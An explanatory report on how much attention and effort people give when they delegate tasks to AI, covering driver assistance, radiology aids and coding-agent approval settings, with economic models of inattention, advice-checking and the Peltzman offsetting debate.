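# Human attention and effort when delegating decisions to AI systems

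## What a person still has to do when an AI takes over part of a task

People usually still have work to do after they hand part of a task to an AI system. A driver whose car steers itself still has to notice when it steers badly. A doctor whose software marks a shadow on a scan still has to decide whether the shadow matters, and a programmer whose coding assistant tries to delete a folder may still have to approve or refuse. The result depends as much on how closely these people watch, check and think as on the quality of the machine. Economists, psychologists, engineers and lawyers have all studied this human role.

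Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". When a car takes over the steering, for example, the driver has a new job, which is to supervise the steering. Supervising takes less physical effort than steering but can be harder to do well.

### Three forms of delegation

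Driver assistance is an everyday example of an AI that handles some situations and leaves the rest to a person. SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives itself everywhere). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver remains fully responsible. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a short guide from the US road safety agency, describes the driver's duty at this level as "You drive, you monitor". According to a handout from PAVE (2026), a campaign that explains automated driving to the public, this applies even when the driver's feet are off the pedals and they are not steering. At Level 3, the car drives, and the person must take over when the car signals them to.

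A Level 3 driver is nominally free to stop watching but still has to notice some problems. *Level 3 Automated Driving*, by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' trade association, explains that a mechanical failure unrelated to the automation may require the driver to take over even though the car has issued no request. Takeovers with and without a signal require very different kinds of attention. A driver who is reading can notice an alarm, but only one who is already watching will notice a failure that triggers no alarm.

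In medicine, AI commonly advises the doctor on every case. A detection aid for radiology scans each image and marks places that might be abnormal, and the doctor interprets the image. The FDA, the US medical regulator, defines such devices in *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) as those meant to direct the clinician's attention to parts of an image. Some show their marks while the doctor reads ("concurrent" reading), while others wait until the doctor has read the image once unaided ("second" reading). The FDA warns manufacturers that a doctor's performance may depend on that timing, on the size, shape and number of the marks, and on what the doctor knows about the abnormalities the device is meant to find. The doctor keeps the whole task of interpreting the image, but the marks can change how much the doctor looks at the rest of it.

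Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, takes a request such as "fix this bug", reads the relevant files, edits them and runs commands. The programmer can supervise by approving actions one at a time, approving a plan before any editing starts, interrupting when something looks wrong, answering the agent's questions, or reading through the changes afterwards.

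What the programmer still has to do depends heavily on a setting. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode asks for permission before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead of the person. Manual approval was the default until August 2026, when Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the switch for most subscribers. Many programmers immediately had far fewer requests to answer, although the model that writes the code had not changed.

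All three arrangements can occur within one profession. In breast screening, two radiologists often read each mammogram. The review *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* describes studies in which the software only offered advice and the radiologist made every decision. In other studies, the software replaced one of the two radiologists, and a human specialist settled disagreements. In others, it cleared the lowest-risk scans with no human reader and left the rest to people, the same division of labour as in a car that drives the easy stretches.

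### Attention and effort

Attention is how closely a person watches or processes a task. Economists who model it often use a number, *m*, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, interpret this scale as the economist Xavier Gabaix does. A fully attentive person responds to the actual situation, and a person who pays no attention responds to the average situation they would have expected. Someone in between responds to a mix of the two, so a half-attentive driver who suddenly has to take the wheel steers partly for the road ahead and partly for the road as it usually is.

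Effort is the demanding work of attending, checking or finding information, and is written as *e* in models of advice and pay. Attention and effort usually rise together, but one can be high while the other is low. A tired driver may work hard to watch the road and take in very little, while a radiologist with twenty years' experience may see a great deal in a glance.

Nobody can observe either one directly, so researchers rely on stand-ins.

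- Gaze is the natural choice for driving. A camera records whether the driver's eyes are on the road, the dashboard or a phone. It cannot record whether the driver is thinking about the road.
- Time is cheap to collect in any task that happens on a screen. A long pause may mean careful thought, or it may mean coffee.
- Clicks work where the researcher can hide information. Dell’Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, asked recruiters to judge job applications on a web page where each part of a candidate's CV stayed hidden until the recruiter pressed a button. The page counted the clicks and the time, so a recruiter who accepted the AI's recommendation without opening anything left a clear trace.
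- Errors caught is the measure closest to what safety requires. Anthropic, testing how well people review a coding agent's requests, swapped one ordinary permission request for a plainly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

Catching an error takes skill as well as attention, because a tester can read a command carefully and still not know what it would do. Real errors are also rare and often go unnoticed, so researchers tend to plant them. A study that relies on a single measure can therefore mislead, and studies that use different measures may disagree without either being wrong.

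### Autonomy, accuracy and decision authority

People speak of a "better" AI as if that were one quality. For the person left in charge it is at least three.

The economists Obidzinski and Oytana define an AI's autonomy, π, as the share of situations it handles without human intervention. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator plans the work and calls on the agent for help, while a consultant gives feedback as the agent plans and carries out long stretches of work. Neither definition refers to how capable the AI is. A highly capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before each step, and a mediocre one can run unattended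 on a simple job.

Accuracy is how often the AI's answer or prediction is right. Dell'Acqua gave some recruiters an algorithm that was right for roughly 85% of applicants and gave others one that was right for roughly 75%. The algorithms differed in accuracy, but neither had any autonomy because the recruiter decided on every applicant.

Decision authority is the right to make the final choice when the person and the AI both have a view. A radiologist who reads a mammogram with the AI's marks on the screen has this authority, but software that clears low-risk mammograms by itself has it for those scans. Participants in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) gave separate answers about how much work an AI should carry out, how closely people should stay involved and who should have the last word.

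Accuracy, autonomy and decision authority each change the person's job differently. When an AI's advice becomes more accurate, the person still sees every case, but any single check is less likely to find a mistake. When its autonomy rises, the person sees fewer cases and has to be ready for the ones that remain. Transferring decision authority to the AI can remove the point of checking, since the person has little reason to look for errors they aren't allowed to correct. Perhaps the most awkward combination is a Level 2 car whose steering becomes more accurate every year. The car is still officially Level 2, so the driver has the same duty to monitor it, but sees fewer and fewer of the errors that make monitoring necessary.

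### Why attention runs short

Loewenstein and Wojtowicz (2023), in *The Economics of Attention*, define attention as the selective use of a "scarce, rivalrous mental resource". Rivalrous means that attention given to one thing is unavailable for another. Economists therefore call attention costly even when it involves no strain, because the person could have used it for something else. Herbert Simon, who worked in both economics and psychology, made this point in 1971, writing that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models this scarcity for one person in charge of several AI agents at once, whose questions all compete for that person's attention.

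Attention takes effort, and people can choose how much of it to give a task. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker with an AI tool who has three options: do the job by hand, delegate it and accept the result, or delegate it and check. Checking makes sense when the errors it is likely to catch would do enough harm to justify the effort. The theory of rational inattention builds on this idea. It implies that someone who stops checking a very reliable system may be behaving sensibly, even though they will still miss the rare mistake.

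A second reason for choosing less attention, separate from the machine's reliability, is moral hazard, which means taking less care because someone or something else bears part of the consequences. The standard example is insurance. With AI, moral hazard depends on liability rules, which can leave the user with all of the harm from an accident or only a share of it. A doctor might skip a check to save effort because the software is nearly always right, or because the hospital will take the blame. Only the second is moral hazard, and an outside observer may find it hard to tell the two apart.

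Psychologists accept much of this and add that attention is limited in ways that nobody chooses. In 1890 William James described attention as a withdrawal from some things in order to deal effectively with others. Loewenstein and Wojtowicz note that most of this selection is automatic, and they sort what steers it into three groups. Stimuli such as a loud noise capture attention whatever the person wants. People also direct their attention, sometimes deliberately, according to their goals, memories and beliefs. Feelings such as boredom and curiosity arise involuntarily and make it more or less pleasant to keep looking at something. Boredom is the obvious hazard for anyone watching a machine that hardly ever fails, and people tend to get worse at spotting rare signals the longer they watch (the vigilance decrement).

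Some people do not know their own limits. Obidzinski and Oytana distinguish "sophisticated" users, who foresee that their attention will slip, from "naive" users, who do not. People cannot sensibly decide how much effort to put into correcting a weakness they are unaware of, so the two economists model attention in two ways. In one version, attention simply drops as the machine's autonomy grows. In the other, users who know their limits decide how much effort to put into staying attentive. If inattention is a choice, pay and penalties should change it. To the extent that it is a limit, a better alarm or a shorter shift looks more promising than a larger fine.

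### The comparison with acting alone

Any claim that people give too little attention to AI needs a standard of comparison, and the natural one is the same person doing the whole task without the AI. Obidzinski and Oytana use this comparison in their model, where a person who does not buy the system has to intervene in every situation and a buyer intervenes only in those the system cannot handle. Dell'Acqua used it in an experiment by having one group of recruiters work without any algorithm. The central question is whether people attend to a task more or less closely with an AI's help than they would alone, and whether the outcome is better or worse.

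The baseline for comparison should include some inattention, because drivers in ordinary cars daydream and radiologists without software miss things. Less attention does not necessarily lead to worse outcomes. When a car rarely needs its driver, a distracted driver has fewer chances to cause a crash, but each one is more dangerous, so the overall risk depends on the size of both effects. The comparison also depends on whether attention is measured in total or per piece of work. Someone who supervises four coding agents may pay full attention all day and still give each piece of work less attention than they would have given a single piece done by hand.

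In theory, help from an AI often lowers a worker's effort. In the simplest case that *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) considers, the AI is fully reliable and the worker's skill is fixed. Each extra bit of help then reduces what the worker gains from trying harder, so effort falls while output rises. Economists call such help a substitute for effort, and the resulting fall is effort crowd-out.

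AI help can also complement a person's effort by making it more productive. *Course design in the age of AI* (2026) contrasts a student who tells an AI to do the homework with one who breaks the homework into pieces and uses the AI to get through them faster. The second student gets more done per hour, which is a reason to work more hours. In the model in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), a student who uses AI as a tutor gets more out of research and so does more of it. A student who lets the AI write the essay has less reason to study the subject, because knowing it no longer improves the submitted essay. This student still does some writing, such as taking notes, because writing is also a way to learn.

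The same tool can both save a person work and add to it within minutes. A radiologist interviewed for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* described reading the X-ray and forming a view before looking at what the software had marked. If the software had flagged the area that already concerned the radiologist, the radiologist stopped searching. If it had flagged a different area, the radiologist went back and examined that area further.

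## How much attention is worth paying when the AI handles most situations

People who supervise an AI usually have to decide how closely to watch it before they know whether they will need to step in. For example, the driver of a partly automated car has to stay attentive for the whole trip to be ready, but that attention helps only on the stretches the car can't handle. As the car improves, those stretches get shorter, so the same effort brings less benefit.

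Obidzinski and Oytana put this reasoning into a small model that extends their work on liability. The AI handles a share π of situations and leaves the remaining 1 − π to the user. If the user has to step in, the expected harm is H(m), which falls as attention *m* rises and reaches zero at full attention. Attention also has a cost, c(m), which rises more steeply as *m* increases. The user chooses *m* before learning whether the AI will hand over.

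The two economists simplify a good deal to reach this result. They assume that the AI never causes harm in the situations it handles and that stepping in requires only attention from the user. They also assume in this version that every user is sophisticated, meaning aware that their attention can slip.

### The condition for chosen attention

Take a user who bears all of the harm. This person's expected cost is

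(1 − π) × H(m) + c(m)

and the best choice of attention is the one at which

c′(m) = (1 − π) × [−H′(m)]

The left side is the cost of a little more attention. The term in square brackets is the harm that this extra attention prevents when the user has to step in (the minus sign is there because H falls as attention rises). It is multiplied by 1 − π, the share of situations in which the user has to step in. If the right side is larger than the left, more attention is worthwhile, and if it is smaller, the user is watching too closely.

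When the user acts alone, π = 0 and the condition becomes c′(m) = −H′(m). (The 2024 working paper omits the minus sign, which is an error because more attention lowers harm.) The two conditions differ only by the factor 1 − π. At π = 0.9, a little more attention prevents on average a tenth of the harm it would prevent for someone working alone but takes just as much effort, so the user chooses to give less attention.

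Obidzinski and Oytana let the user bear only a share α of the harm, which multiplies the right side of the condition by α. They state in a footnote that attention falls with autonomy only if the manufacturer is liable for part of the harm (α below 1). Their condition does not support this. When α = 1, the manufacturer bears none of the harm, but the factor 1 − π remains, so raising π still shrinks the benefit of attention and *m* still falls. The fall disappears only when α = 0, because a user who bears none of the harm chooses no attention at any level of autonomy. The footnote would be correct if it were about the gap between the attention users choose and the attention that would be best for everyone, which does close when the user bears all the harm.

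### An illustration

In a hypothetical example, let *m* be the user's level of attention, ½h(1 − m)² the harm from an intervention, and ½km² the burden of attention. The constant *h* sets how much damage an inattentive user does, and *k* sets how burdensome attention is. The user bears all the harm, and *h* is nine times *k*, so mistakes do a lot of harm compared with the effort of avoiding them.

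With these formulas, a little more attention costs km and prevents h(1 − m) of harm per intervention. The condition becomes km = (1 − π)h(1 − m), and solving it gives

m = x / (1 + x), where x = (1 − π)h / k

The quantity *x* compares the stakes, adjusted for how rarely the user has to act, with the effort of paying attention. When the user works alone, *x* is 9 and attention is 0.90.

| Autonomy π | Attention *m* | Harm per intervention | Expected harm | Attention cost | Total cost |
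|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (acting alone) | 0.90 | 0.045k | 0.045k | 0.405k | 0.45k |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.149k | 0.074k | 0.335k | 0.41k |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 1.25k | 0.125k | 0.112k | 0.24k |
| 0.99 | 0.08 | 3.79k | 0.038k | 0.003k | 0.04k |

When an AI handles nine situations in ten, the user intervenes a tenth as often, but each intervention involves about 28 times as much harm because the user is paying much less attention. Expected harm therefore nearly triples. At 99% autonomy, the user intervenes a hundredth as often and each intervention involves 84 times as much harm, so expected harm is slightly lower than with no autonomy.

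Expected harm is ½k × *x*/(1 + *x*)², which is largest when *x* is 1 and attention is one half. Here, that corresponds to an autonomy of about 89%. Autonomy has to exceed roughly 98.8% before expected harm falls below that of the same person acting alone, so by this measure much of the range below that is worse than no automation.

Total cost, by contrast, is ½km, which keeps falling as autonomy rises. The reason applies beyond these formulas. When autonomy rises, a user who keeps their attention the same is already better off because they intervene less often, and readjusting their attention can only improve on that.

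If the user stayed as alert as before at 90% autonomy, expected harm would drop from the 0.125k in the table to 0.0045k. But keeping attention at 0.90 takes 0.405k of effort, so the total of harm and effort would be 0.41k instead of 0.24k. The user would be putting in 0.29k of extra effort to prevent 0.12k of harm.

### When more autonomy lowers harm

Obidzinski and Oytana state the general condition under which more autonomy lowers expected harm:

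(dH/dπ) × (1 − π)/H < 1

The left side is an elasticity. It measures the percentage by which harm per intervention grows when interventions become 1% rarer. If each intervention does half a percent more harm, expected harm falls; if each does 2% more, expected harm rises. (The paper describes the left side as the elasticity of total expected harm, but the formula is for harm per intervention.)

In the illustration, the elasticity is 2m. It is 1.8 for someone acting alone, so early gains in autonomy increase harm, and it falls below 1 once attention drops below one half. Whether harm rises therefore depends on how attentive the user is at the start. If *h* had been smaller than *k*, a person working alone would have been less than half attentive to begin with, and every increase in autonomy would have reduced harm. Partial automation can reduce attention most in jobs that people do carefully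 on their own. Other formulas would move the peak in harm or remove it.

Obidzinski and Oytana assume for most of their analysis that the condition holds, so more autonomy always means less harm once someone is using the AI. They allow that it may fail where the user faces a complex choice or complex information. In the numerical example that opens their paper, however, expected harm rises and then falls as autonomy increases. Users without an AI always intervene and cause a harm of 10 each time. With a low-autonomy AI, they intervene 60% of the time and cause a harm of 20 each time, and with a high-autonomy AI, they intervene 20% of the time and cause a harm of 30. Expected harm is therefore 10, 12 and 6. The total cost to society, which also includes the burden of intervening and the price of developing the AI, falls from 50 to 41 to 39.

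### Peltzman and the safer car

Economists debated a similar problem long before cars could steer themselves. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman proposed that the safety equipment the US government had begun to require in the 1960s encouraged riskier driving. Drivers want to arrive quickly as well as safely, so if a seat belt makes a crash less dangerous, some will drive faster. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he found signs of "some increase in driver risk-taking" since regulation began. Economists call this response offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect.

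A belt reduces the harm when something goes wrong, and autonomy reduces how often the person has to deal with things going wrong. In the illustration above, attention depends only on the product of that harm and the number of interventions, so a device that halved *h* would lower attention exactly as much as an AI that halved the number of interventions. For the careful person acting alone, the device would raise expected harm from 0.045k to 0.074k, because the drop in attention would more than cancel the protection.

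Peltzman's theory allows that result but doesn't require it, so the size of the response has to be measured. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, explain that a driver who gets an airbag might keep the whole benefit as extra safety, use all of it to drive faster at the same level of safety, do some of each, or speed up so much that they end up less safe than before. They apply the same logic to parents who watch a baby less closely in a bath seat meant to prevent drowning, which is about as close to supervising an AI as the older examples get.

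Peltzman's own data pointed to a complete offset. In the interview *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, by Peltzman and Strong, Peltzman recalled that the 1966 rules had led to more accidents, which tended to be less harmful, and no change in the number of drivers killed. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977) summarises the claim slightly differently, as lives saved inside cars and lost outside them. Peltzman no longer defends the statistics, calling the study "a primitive piece of work", but stands by the theory and regards the size of the response as the open question.

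Later researchers mostly found that drivers offset less of the benefit of safety devices than Peltzman had estimated. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in trends over time, but the engineering benefit of the devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated Peltzman's model on richer data and found little or no offsetting.

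Seat-belt laws allow a neater test, because pedestrians and cyclists don't benefit from a driver's belt. If belted drivers take more risks, more people outside cars should die. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found no significant support for this effect. *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. Laws that let police stop a driver just for not wearing a belt were associated with 5 to 9% fewer deaths among people in vehicles, and in the main estimates deaths among people outside them did not change. But when populous states were given more weight, three of four estimates showed more deaths outside vehicles after a state tightened a weaker law. This hints at offsetting, but the result doesn't hold in every reasonable analysis.

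The idea persists partly because of a discrepancy in seat belt research. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, point out that crash tests and studies of crash reports find that belts cut deaths by 40 to 60%, while studies of whole populations find about 10%. They attribute much of the gap to behaviour. Crash tests leave out drivers' choices, and police reports include only people who crashed, so neither shows whether drivers changed their habits and had more or fewer accidents as a result. Their criticism is fair, but some of the gap arises because a seat belt law persuades only some people to buckle up, so the fall in deaths after it passes understates how much a belt protects someone who wears it.

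The most quoted evidence outside Peltzman's work that drivers completely offset safety gains is weaker than its headline finding suggests. Winston and colleagues followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996 and found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries. They concluded that drivers were trading the extra safety for speedier trips. But the original sample contained only 16 accidents with an evident injury or worse. Their best estimate was that airbags cut the chance of such an injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25%. That estimate is consistent with no benefit and with the 40% reduction that was the most government engineers had predicted.

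Stronger evidence that people offset much of a safety gain by taking more risks comes from Formula One drivers, who have an unusual appetite for speed. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that they became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties about the same. Racing drivers also have more to gain from using up a safety margin, since it may win them the race, while a commuter would get home only a couple of minutes earlier.

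Most of this research concerns speed and risk, and attention has to be inferred. *The Peltzman Hypothesis Revisited* (1993) is an exception. It found evidence in accident reports that inattentive driving, as well as aggressive driving, became more common as driving became safer. Maheshri and Winston's objection applies to this study, since accident reports leave out inattentive drivers who didn't crash.

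*AI at the Wheel* (Maheshri, Winston and Wu, 2026) compared versions of the same car model in Texas that received driver-assistance features, such as automatic emergency braking and lane-departure warnings, in different years from 2010 to 2018. Cars with the features had 14% fewer single-vehicle accidents and 11% fewer accidents involving other vehicles. Fatal single-vehicle accidents fell by about a third. The estimate for fatal accidents with other vehicles was too imprecise to show whether they rose or fell, ranging from 22% fewer to 28% more. These figures already include any change in how people drove, so if drivers did text more or watch the road less, that did not cancel out the whole safety gain.

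Two of the three authors also wrote the airbag study, so they do not dismiss offsetting. However, these systems differ from an AI that takes over the driving. An emergency brake acts after the driver has missed something, and a warning can wake a driver up and may even raise attention. Neither relieves the driver of much ordinary work. The Texas results give good reason to doubt that the rising stretch of harm in the illustration applies to every safety aid, but they leave open whether it applies to a car that steers for hours at a time.

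### When paying less attention is a mistake

In the model, a user whose attention drops from 0.90 to 0.47 when an AI is introduced has made no error. Expected harm rises, but the user bears that harm and has judged the saved effort to be worth more than the added harm. Requiring the old level of attention would make the user worse off.

Moral hazard can distort a user's judgement of how much attention to give, and that judgement doesn't account for attention that slips against the user's will. A user can also misjudge how reliable the AI is. Suppose the AI in the illustration handles 90% of situations and its user believes it handles 99%. The user picks an attention of 0.08, which would be right for the better machine. Expected harm is then 0.38k, three times what it would have been with a correct belief, and harm and effort together come to 0.38k instead of 0.24k. That is still less than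 the 0.45k of acting alone, so the user may never see a reason to complain. Anyone measuring only attention would record the same 0.08 for this person and for a well-informed user of the better machine.

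## When the AI gives advice: deciding whether to check it

A recruiter with an AI adviser sees the advice first and can then decide, for each candidate, whether to look further, whereas a driver has to choose a level of attention in advance. The recruiter's attention depends on how much doubt the advice leaves. The recruiter might accept a confident recommendation in seconds and spend ten minutes on a candidate the AI rates as borderline.

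### A model with a fixed cost of checking

Dell'Acqua set out a simple model of this choice alongside the experiment with recruiters. A share *p* of candidates are good and the rest are bad. The AI gives each candidate a score, *s*, between 0 and 1. Good candidates' scores follow the density a × s^(a−1) and bad candidates' scores follow a × (1 − s)^(a−1), where *a* is the AI's precision. When *a* is 1, both densities are flat and the score carries no information. As *a* rises, good candidates' scores concentrate near 1 and bad candidates' scores near 0.

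The recruiter knows *p* and *a*, and uses Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to work out the chance that the candidate is good:

P = p × s^(a−1) / [p × s^(a−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − s)^(a−1)]

Economists call P the posterior. If half of all candidates are good, a score of 0.75 gives a posterior of 75% when the AI's precision is 2 and 90% when it is 3, so the same score is more convincing when it comes from a more precise AI.

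The recruiter can hire or reject based on P alone, or check first. A check takes effort worth C and always reveals the truth. A correct decision is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth 0. Checking therefore yields 1 − C, while deciding without checking yields an expected P from hiring or 1 − P from rejecting. Checking is worthwhile only when P lies between C and 1 − C.

Suppose C is 0.1, so checking is worth 0.90. If the advice leaves the recruiter 95% sure, accepting it is worth 0.95, so the recruiter accepts and is wrong about one such candidate in twenty. If the advice leaves the recruiter only 85% sure, accepting it is worth 0.85, so the recruiter checks and makes no errors, which means the weaker advice leads to more accurate decisions.

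### Why a more precise AI can lower joint accuracy

Joint accuracy is how often the recruiter and the AI together reach the right decision. The table shows it for different levels of precision when C is 0.1 and half the candidates are good.

| AI precision *a* | AI alone is right | Candidates checked | Joint errors | Recruiter's payoff after effort | Joint errors if checks are 98% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
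| 1 (no information) | 50% | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 75% | 80% | 1.0% | 0.91 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 88% | 41% | 1.6% | 0.94 | 2.4% |
| 5 | 97% | 10% | 0.7% | 0.98 | 0.8% |

With a useless AI, the recruiter checks everyone and makes no mistakes. With a perfect AI, nobody needs to check and there are again no mistakes. At every level in between, some of the advice is convincing enough to accept and occasionally wrong. Joint accuracy is therefore U-shaped in the AI's precision. In this example the lowest point comes at a precision of about 2.8, where the AI alone is right about 86% of the time. (The formula for joint accuracy in Dell’Acqua's proof treats the chance that a rejected candidate was good as accuracy, when it is the chance of an error. The argument survives the slip.)

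The recruiter and the AI together are still far more accurate than the AI alone. At a precision of 2, the AI alone is wrong about a quarter of the candidates, while the pair are wrong about 1%. But no imperfect AI makes the recruiter more accurate than they could be without it, because in this model a recruiter who checks everyone never errs.

The U-shape also appears only if the recruiter would have checked candidates without the AI. If only 5% of candidates were good, a recruiter without the AI would reject them all unread, since that is right 95% of the time and checking takes more effort than it is worth. Any AI could then only raise accuracy. The danger is in jobs where people would otherwise look carefully, as with the attentive driver whose car took over most of the work.

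Perfect checking is the least realistic assumption. Dell'Acqua adopts it to keep the mathematics simple and notes that if effort improved a decision without guaranteeing that it was correct, the curve would look like a J instead of a U. In the last column of the table, for example, a check takes an effort of 0.08 and is right 98% of the time, and the recruiter acts on its result. The recruiter still checks whenever the advice leaves them less than 90% sure. As the AI improves, errors rise from 2% to 2.6% and then fall well below 2%, so the recruiter makes fewer errors with a good enough AI than alone.

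### When distrust helps

People sometimes underestimate an algorithm's accuracy, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In Dell'Acqua's model, this mistake improves joint accuracy. Suppose the AI has a precision of 3 and the recruiter believes it is 2. The recruiter checks 73% of candidates instead of 41%, and errors fall from 1.6% to 0.1%. But for the recruiter, the extra effort outweighs the gain from higher accuracy, so the recruiter's payoff falls from 0.94 to 0.93.

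This result depends entirely on the assumption that checks are perfect. A perfect check never replaces a right answer with a wrong one, so checking too often only wastes effort. If checks are right only 90% of the time, a suspicious recruiter who follows them over advice that is 95% reliable will double the number of errors. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that the model leaves out cases in which the AI is better than the person, who is too confident to notice. Those cases become more common as AI improves, so the theorem is weak support for encouraging distrust in general.

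### Thinking a little or a lot

Dell’Acqua's recruiter either looks up the full truth or doesn't look at all. Models of rational inattention, which began with the economist Christopher Sims, let people think as much or as little as they like and charge them for the information they take in. The usual measure of information is the fall in entropy. For someone who gives a statement a probability μ of being true, entropy is

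H(μ) = −μ ln μ − (1 − μ) ln(1 − μ)

Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is zero for a person who is certain and highest, at about 0.69, for someone who thinks the odds are even. The effort of thinking equals λ times the drop in entropy a person expects from it. λ, the effort per unit of information, is higher for someone who is rushed or juggling several tasks.

Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, used this cost to study a person who receives a prediction from a machine. Their formulas imply that without the machine, a person choosing between two answers thinks only if their belief lies between two limits:

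1 / (e^(1/λ) + 1) and e^(1/λ) / (e^(1/λ) + 1)

Someone who does think continues until their belief reaches either limit. When λ is about 0.455, the limits are 10% and 90%, the same as for the recruiter with a checking cost of 0.1. But the two models make different predictions about how advice affects accuracy.

Without advice, this person starts from even odds, thinks until they are 90% sure, and is wrong 10% of the time. If advice leaves them 85% sure, they think a little more, until they reach 90%. If it leaves them 95% sure, they accept it without further thought and are wrong 5% of the time. Either way, they make no more mistakes than they would alone. Dell'Acqua's recruiter also accepts advice that is 95% reliable, but skips a check that would have been flawless. Whether accepting advice lowers accuracy depends on how accurate the skipped check would have been.

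The cost of effort also differs. A check lowers the recruiter's payoff by 0.1 whatever the AI has reported. With an entropy cost, moving from even odds to 90% certainty lowers the payoff by about 0.17, while moving from 85% to 90% lowers it by about 0.04. Good advice reduces the effort needed to reach a given level of certainty, so people add some thinking of their own instead of choosing between a full check and none.

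### How accurate advice can mean more work

Boyacı and colleagues model a machine that reads part of the evidence perfectly and has no access to the rest. If its part is negative, the answer is certainly no. If its part is positive, the chance of yes goes up, and the person has to weigh the remaining evidence. They prove that such a machine never lowers overall accuracy or the person's payoff after accounting for effort, but that it can increase false positives and make people think harder.

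All of this can happen at once, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 5% of patients have a condition and λ is 0.455 as before. Without the machine, the doctor is already 95% sure that any given patient is healthy, so she doesn't think further and misses every case. The machine shows for certain that 90% of patients are healthy and leaves the other 10% with an even chance of being ill. The doctor now thinks about each of those remaining patients until she is 90% sure. Accuracy rises from 95% to 99%, missed cases fall from 5% of patients to 0.5%, and false alarms rise from none to 0.5%. Average effort rises from zero to 0.017 per patient, well below the gain from better decisions.

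A positive result from the machine raises the doctor's effort because it makes the doctor unsure of something they had assumed. When a result leaves a person at least as sure as before, effort falls. Boyacı and colleagues find that effort rises for people with a high λ, who are under time pressure or doing several things at once. Without the machine, many of them would have guessed. An employer who introduces such a tool to relieve overworked staff may therefore give them more to think about, even when the tool works as intended.

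The guarantee about accuracy still holds if the machine makes errors at a known rate or if the person only partly believes its signals. In both cases, however, a negative result is no longer conclusive, and missed cases can also rise. Missed cases and false alarms can't both rise at once, since overall accuracy would then fall. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) applies the same framework to search, where users must also decide how much effort to put into telling the AI what they want before they rely on its suggestions.

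### When advice lowers the quality of decisions

The models so far treat all mistakes as equally bad. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that counting correct answers is a poor measure of decision quality. A doctor may do well to follow up a mark on the skin as melanoma even when psoriasis is more likely, because missing a melanoma is much worse than missing psoriasis. A doctor can also make the best possible judgement on the available evidence and still be wrong. It is better to value each decision by its expected payoff, which takes the stakes into account.

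In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study when AI advice can lower that expected payoff for someone who then gathers more information in the way that is best for them. They exclude the effort of gathering information from the payoff, because an employer or a patient usually sees only the decision.

Their test uses a curve showing how good a person's decision will be for each belief they might start from, after they do whatever thinking seems worthwhile. Advice replaces a starting belief with a spread of possible beliefs that average out to it. If the curve is convex, meaning that its value at an average of two beliefs never exceeds the average of its values at those beliefs, no advice can lower decision quality. Otherwise, some advice will.

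Dell'Acqua's recruiter fails this test. At even odds, the recruiter checks and is always right, so the curve's value is 1. At 5% or 95%, the recruiter doesn't check, and the value is 0.95. Advice that moves the recruiter from even odds to either of those beliefs therefore lowers accuracy.

Chen and colleagues prove that when there are only two possible states of the world, such as ill or healthy, advice never lowers decision quality, whatever the stakes. Their theorem assumes that the effort of checking depends on how much uncertainty it removes, so learning the truth takes less effort the surer the person already is. Dell'Acqua's model also has two states, but its results differ because learning the truth takes a fixed amount of effort.

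With three states, advice can do harm even under the entropy cost. Chen and colleagues give the example of a treatment that slightly helps the 30% of patients with mild illness (a gain of 1), greatly helps the 10% with severe illness (a gain of 3) and injures the other 60% (a loss of 3). A doctor working alone investigates, then treats 86% of the severe patients, 44% of the mild ones and about 1% of those the treatment would injure. The average gain is 0.36 per patient, before subtracting 0.24 for the effort of investigating.

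Now an AI identifies every severe patient without error, and the doctor treats them all without further tests. Once these patients are set apart, treatment would injure two in three of those who remain. These odds are too poor to justify searching for the mild patients, so the doctor treats none of the rest. The average gain falls by about 18%, from 0.36 to 0.30, because the mild patients had accounted for 0.13 of the original gain. The doctor is still better off, because this saves all of the 0.24 in effort.

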